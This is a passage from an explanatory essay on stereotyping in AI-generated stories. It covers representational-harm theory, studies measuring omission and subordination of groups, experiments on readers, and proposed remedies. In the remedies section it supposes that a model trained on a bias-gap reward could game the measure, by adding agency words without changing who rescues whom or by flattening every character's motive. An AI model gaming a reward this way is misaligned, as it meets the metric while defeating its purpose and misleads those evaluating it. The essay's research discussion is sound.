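Some researchers think a portrayal can be harmful even if nobody measures an effect. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and Scheidegger, 2019) describes a 2017 talk in which Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, gave the example of a system that represents Black people as inherently more criminal. She considered this a harm whether or not anyone bases a hiring decision on it.

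*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveys 146 papers on "bias" in language technology. Of these, 23 gave only a vague reason for their work, or none. Thirty cited the unfair allocation of resources or opportunities, such as jobs or credit, as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also ask them to treat representational harms as "harmful in their own right", because language helps to keep some groups above others. One of their examples is the stereotypes of Black women in literature and news media, which have served to justify continued oppression.

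That reason is still partly about effects. If a portrayal is wrong because it helps keep a group down, it matters whether the portrayal has that effect.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to separate stereotyping from the harm it causes. They start from the idea that saying something is also doing something. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt. In the same way, stereotyping is something a system does, and the harm is its effect on the world. However, they count the reinforcement of a harmful social hierarchy as an effect that occurs as soon as the system produces the text, while changes in people's beliefs may come then or later. On this account, no experiment on readers could show that a stereotyping text was harmless.

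The account is also an awkward fit for these stories. Corvi and colleagues classify individual statements, such as "Gay men are not very masculine", and say that their framework would need some adaptation to cover patterns across many outputs. The story about Maria and the science prize contains no such statement, and her motive is stereotyped only as part of a pattern across many stories.

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, take nearly the opposite view. They locate the harm in changes to people's attention, beliefs and feelings, and they argue that "Association alone is not always problematic." A system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may be describing the economy accurately, and the description might help in designing a better policy. A girl would be harmed, in their sense, if what she read made her consider fewer occupations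 or become more anxious about confirming a stereotype. Psychologists already have questionnaires that measure many such changes, though researchers would have to adapt them.

Crawford's view is persuasive for plainly demeaning portrayals, but less so for a small shift from agency towards communion. Most people would object to the criminality example even without a study of its effects. Wanting to help one's friends is not a degrading motive, so the objection to giving it to girls more often than boys depends largely on how the imbalance affects them.

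Blodgett and colleagues' question about who is harmed is also hard to answer, because if stories teach children what to want, the differences could harm both girls and boys. The bedtime stories for daughters contained fewer words about assertiveness, and those for sons contained 14 per cent fewer words about friendliness.

### Omission, subordination and stereotyping

*Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to argue that the differences are harmful. The researchers collected the texts between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, so the results describe models that are now several generations old.

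The prompts were open-ended, meaning that they didn't mention race, gender or sexuality. They covered 50 American scenarios at school, at work and in relationships. Each scenario had one version without a power difference, such as a student who excels in science, and one version with it, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one:

> 50 scenarios × 2 versions × 1,000 stories × 5 models = 500,000 stories

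Shieh and colleagues look for three harms. One is *omission*, which means that a group appears less often than it should. They measure it by dividing the group's share of the characters by its share of the US population, using only the prompts without a power difference. Female characters scored about 1.07, so they were slightly over-represented. Characters with non-binary pronouns scored 0.10, meaning they appeared at a tenth of their share of the population.

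*Subordination* means that a group more often gets the weaker role, such as the struggling student, the patient or the partner who can't pay the bill. The measure is again a ratio:

> subordination ratio = group's share of the subordinate characters / group's share of the dominant characters

A ratio above 1 means that the group is more often subordinate. The names in the school stories show how it works. Because every story with a mentor has one star and one struggling student, the raw counts can stand in for the shares:

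> Sarah: 5,939 struggling students / 10,925 star students = 0.54
>
> Maria: 13,580 struggling students / 364 star students = 37

Both names are female, so gender can't explain the contrast. Sarah is mostly a white name in the American records the researchers used, and Maria is mostly a Latina one.

Women were generally dominant in the school stories, including those about maths, and generally subordinate in the work stories. The pattern also varied by race. Asian women had a subordination ratio of 0.45 at school and 3.75 at work, while Asian men had a ratio of 7.70 at school and one not clearly different from 1 at work. According to the abstract, the models were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to omit or subordinate minority characters, but the most extreme ratios come from names strongly associated with a race, and the results for gender alone are all far smaller.

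The man was better off in 9,483 of the 14,282 stories (66 per cent) about a man and a woman with unequal finances. Whether that exaggerates reality depends on how often men earn more than their partners.

To assess *stereotyping*, the researchers read stories closely. In one, Priya, a new employee from India, is "grateful" to John for teaching her the job. Her gratitude would be unobjectionable in a single story, but the models put a Priya in the subordinate role at work 490 times and never in the dominant one. In another story, a social worker called Sara finds food and support for Jamal, an unemployed father, and tells him, "Helping people is my calling." Her motive is communal, but she also has the power. A communal motive therefore doesn't always put a character in a weak position, and measuring only motives would not show who depends on whom.

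Shieh and colleagues argue that such stories can damage readers' self-image and school performance. They base this on earlier psychological research into stereotypes and did not test any readers.

### Experiments on readers and viewers

The closest evidence about stories comes from a study of children who listened to stories written by people. *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) tested 336 children aged 6 to 11 at a science centre. A researcher read each child two short stories, each about a boy and a girl. In the stereotyped version, the boys loved maths and grew up to have jobs such as maths professor, while the girls loved reading and grew up to have jobs such as writer. Another version swapped the genders, and a control version was about swimming and tennis.

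The children then sorted pictures and spoken words with two buttons. In one round, boys shared a button with maths and girls with reading, and in the other, boys shared a button with reading and girls with maths. A child who is faster when boys and maths share a button probably associates the two. A score of zero means no association either way.

| Stories the child heard | Average association of maths with boys |
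|---|---|
| Boys like maths, girls like reading | 0.20 |
| Swimming and tennis | 0.10 |
| Girls like maths, boys like reading | 0.02 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about half a standard deviation, which is large for two short stories. The gap between the stereotyped and control stories is smaller, at 0.30 standard deviations, and less certain, because the researchers tested the control group a few months later instead of assigning children to it at random. The stories had no detectable effect on how strongly the children associated maths with themselves or how much they said they liked it. How long the change lasted is unknown. Block and colleagues cite studies in which brief attempts to reduce adults' racial bias wore off within a day.

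The stories only described what particular characters liked and did, so the experiment supports the idea that children can pick up a stereotype no sentence states. But the stereotype was far stronger than in generated bedtime stories. Every boy and girl the children heard about fitted it perfectly, whereas a generated story for a son has on average half an agency word more than one for a daughter. The experiment also concerned school subjects, and a child might respond differently to patterns in motives or feelings.

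*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on first impressions, with 782 adults in total. The experiments used character descriptions with gender-stereotyped traits, written by GPT-3.5. Recommendations based on stereotyped traits were persuasive even when the AI didn't explain them, which shows that stereotyped AI text can influence a judgement. However, people forming an impression from a recommendation know they are being advised, while a parent reading a bedtime story doesn't expect advice about what girls are like.

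Research on images is further along. In *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva and ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults. They *preregistered* the experiments, which means they recorded their plans in advance, making it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The more stereotyped images a set contained, the more likely people were to choose one. The researchers attribute this both to the images available and to people's existing biases. Knowing that AI images contain stereotypes led people to correct their choices only when the stereotype seemed harmful. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues studied 1,881 people using a simulated image generator and concluded that biased outputs can affect people's implicit biases.

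These results don't transfer easily to stories. Someone who needs a picture of an engineer picks from several, so a set with no women rules out choosing a woman, whereas someone who asks for a story usually gets only one. A picture also shows a person's sex immediately, while a reader has to infer a character's motive and would have to compare many stories to notice a pattern. And people can choose a stereotyped picture without coming to believe the stereotype. Stories could have weaker effects than pictures for these reasons, or stronger ones because a child may hear the same story many times and care about the hero.

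The finding about harmless-looking stereotypes is the most likely to matter for fiction. A gentle heroine looks harmless, so few parents would probably ask for a different heroine, even if they were warned that AI stories may contain stereotypes.

### Objections and replies

Fiction can legitimately describe gendered lives. A novelist who writes about a woman worn out by caring for her parents may be describing the world accurately, and may be angry about it. A model that gave women and men identical motives in every setting would write worse historical novels. This argument is a good defence of individual stories and some patterns, and it resembles Chien and Danks's point about accurate descriptions.

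The defence that a story is realistic requires its portrayal to be accurate. In Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' test, Llama 2 13B missed half of the women's anger, so its sad women were less realistic than angry ones would have been. Realism does not justify a shortage of female talking animals, since many real bears are female. The defence also applies better to a writer who has chosen to portray inequality than to a parent who asked for a bedtime story and didn't mention gender roles.

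Human authors write such stories too, and for some models and some kinds of human writing the gaps are about the same size. A bad pattern is still bad if people started it, as critics often point out, but that doesn't settle whether the model has done any harm. On the definition that Shieh and colleagues adopt, an activity harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, so it matters what the child would have heard otherwise. A generated story that replaces an equally stereotyped picture book leaves her no worse off. If it replaces a better book, or if she now hears more stereotyped stories than before, she may be worse off. Nobody in this literature has measured which of these happens.

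Still, there is reason to worry more about a model than about one author with the same habits, because a few models write for a very large number of families. A family that dislikes an author can pick another, but switching models may not help much, since nearly all the models in the bedtime experiments showed gender differences in the same direction.

Some of the differences flatter women. Female characters are often kinder, happier and more pleasant than male ones, and the villains in Raffini and colleagues' stories were all male. Corvi and colleagues note that stereotypes can be positive, negative or neutral, and they include benevolent sexism, which praises women in ways that can also confine them, for example by portraying them as naturally caring or in need of protection. They also classify praise for a group's bravery in adversity as potentially demeaning, because it reduces people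 to one admirable trait. That could apply to the resilient heroines who often appear in generated stories.

The reply is reasonable, but like Raffini and colleagues' readings, it allows almost any heroine to count as evidence of harm. A fairer test is whether the flattering trait replaces others. Priya's gratitude is a problem because she never does the teaching. If women in the stories were kind and also led expeditions, held grudges and made money as often as men, their kindness would be hard to object to.

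The last objection is about size. The average differences in wording are tiny compared with the variation from one story to the next. In Muthukumarana and colleagues' study, a story for a daughter has about 6.0 agency words and one for a son about 6.5. Suppose that the counts otherwise vary only by chance, in which case the typical variation in the difference is about the square root of the two counts added together:

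> one story each: difference 0.5; chance variation √(6.0 + 6.5) = 3.5
>
> one story a night for a year: difference 186; chance variation √(2,182 + 2,368) = 67

If a son and a daughter each hear one story, the son hears more agency words about 56 times in 100, counting ties as half. After a year of nightly stories, he has heard more than she has over 99 times in 100. Repetition makes the gap more reliable, but its size is still only 8.5 per cent. Real stories vary more than this calculation assumes, and children also hear stories from books, television and grandparents.

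Chien and Danks argue that a tiny change in one person's chance of applying for a job may not justify doing anything, but the same change across a whole population could affect who works in a profession. This answers the objection only if the tiny change exists, and nobody has shown that it does for generated stories. The objection is also weaker when applied to which characters appear and in what roles, because a reader can notice a shortage of female animals, or a cast in which every villain is a man, after a few stories.

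### Remedies

*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) tests a way to correct the balance of characters without retraining the model. The researchers asked for 24 short stories about workers in each of 25 occupational groups and counted the characters by gender and ethnicity. They then showed the model its results and asked it to explain them. For example, one possible explanation generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet was that its training data contained more stories about white and Asian managers. Finally, the researchers included the explanation in a prompt for 24 new stories with a balanced cast.

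For comparison, they also tried simply asking for balance. The table shows the percentage of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Request for balance | Request plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* reports that the explanation helped Claude, but Llama did better with the plain request, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse with the explanation than with no intervention. There was little gender imbalance to fix, because women made up 51.5 per cent of each model's characters with the ordinary prompt. Choosing each character's gender by coin toss would have produced exactly 12 women and 12 men in only about 16 per cent of the groups, and all three models already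 exceeded that share. The method did more for ethnicity, where the original imbalance was larger.

It is unclear whether the method changes anything besides the headcount. The researchers compared the words that described the characters and found that, in Claude's stories about people of Asian and Pacific Islander descent, common words such as "patient" and "explained" gave way to words that suggest more agency, such as "optimized" and "led". They report this comparison by ethnicity, so it can't show whether women's motives became more like men's. The method also works by balancing batches of stories, so it doesn't apply when a parent asks for only one.

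Prompts may not even change who appears in a story. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 7,200 stories about events such as weddings in India. The model still over-represented the dominant religious and caste groups when the prompts encouraged diversity.

Training could reach motives and reactions more directly. Huang and colleagues proposed rewards built from measures of bias. In this kind of training, a program scores what the model writes, and the model becomes more likely to write things that score well. Because one story can't show a gap between men and women, the program would have to compare stories. A simple version, given here only as an illustration, would use pairs of stories from prompts that differ only in the protagonist's gender:

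> reward = quality of both stories − λ × |his score − her score|

The scores could measure power or how often the character wants to help someone, and λ sets how heavily the gap counts against the model.

This is the only remedy of the three that targets why characters act, but the model would learn to satisfy the measure even where the measure is flawed. If the score counts agency words, the model can add "brave" and "determined" to the heroine's description and still have a man rescue her. Counts of agency words agreed poorly with human judges even when no model had been trained to raise them. A score based on COMET would build in its crowdworkers' opinions, such as those about people who make coffee. The model could also close the gap by giving no character an interesting motive, so the formula needs the term for quality. None of the studies described here has trained a story-writing model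 this way, so these are predictions.

If a story's hero is gender-neutral, such as "the bear" or "it", no one can say that the story gives women weaker motives than men. Finkley and colleagues object that such wording removes female characters but leaves many male ones.

Their figures for individual animals support the objection. In the stories set at a river, the models left the gender of the cat, the animal most associated with women, unstated or neutral 89 per cent of the time, while people did so 53 per cent of the time. With dogs, which the models usually make male, the models were neutral 36 per cent of the time and people 43 per cent. In Corvi and colleagues' terms, a developer who adopts this remedy risks replacing stereotyping with *erasure*, the failure to recognise that a group exists.

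Finkley and colleagues acknowledge that neutral wording can be valuable for readers who don't identify as men or women. But most of the neutral animals were called "it", which doesn't represent those readers either. We also don't know whether a neutral hero's motives match those of male heroes, female heroes or neither.

Finkley and colleagues would prefer developers to train models to distribute genders more equally across characters. That would add more heroines but might not change what those characters want or feel. Mickel and colleagues warn that improving who is represented does not address how a model portrays them.
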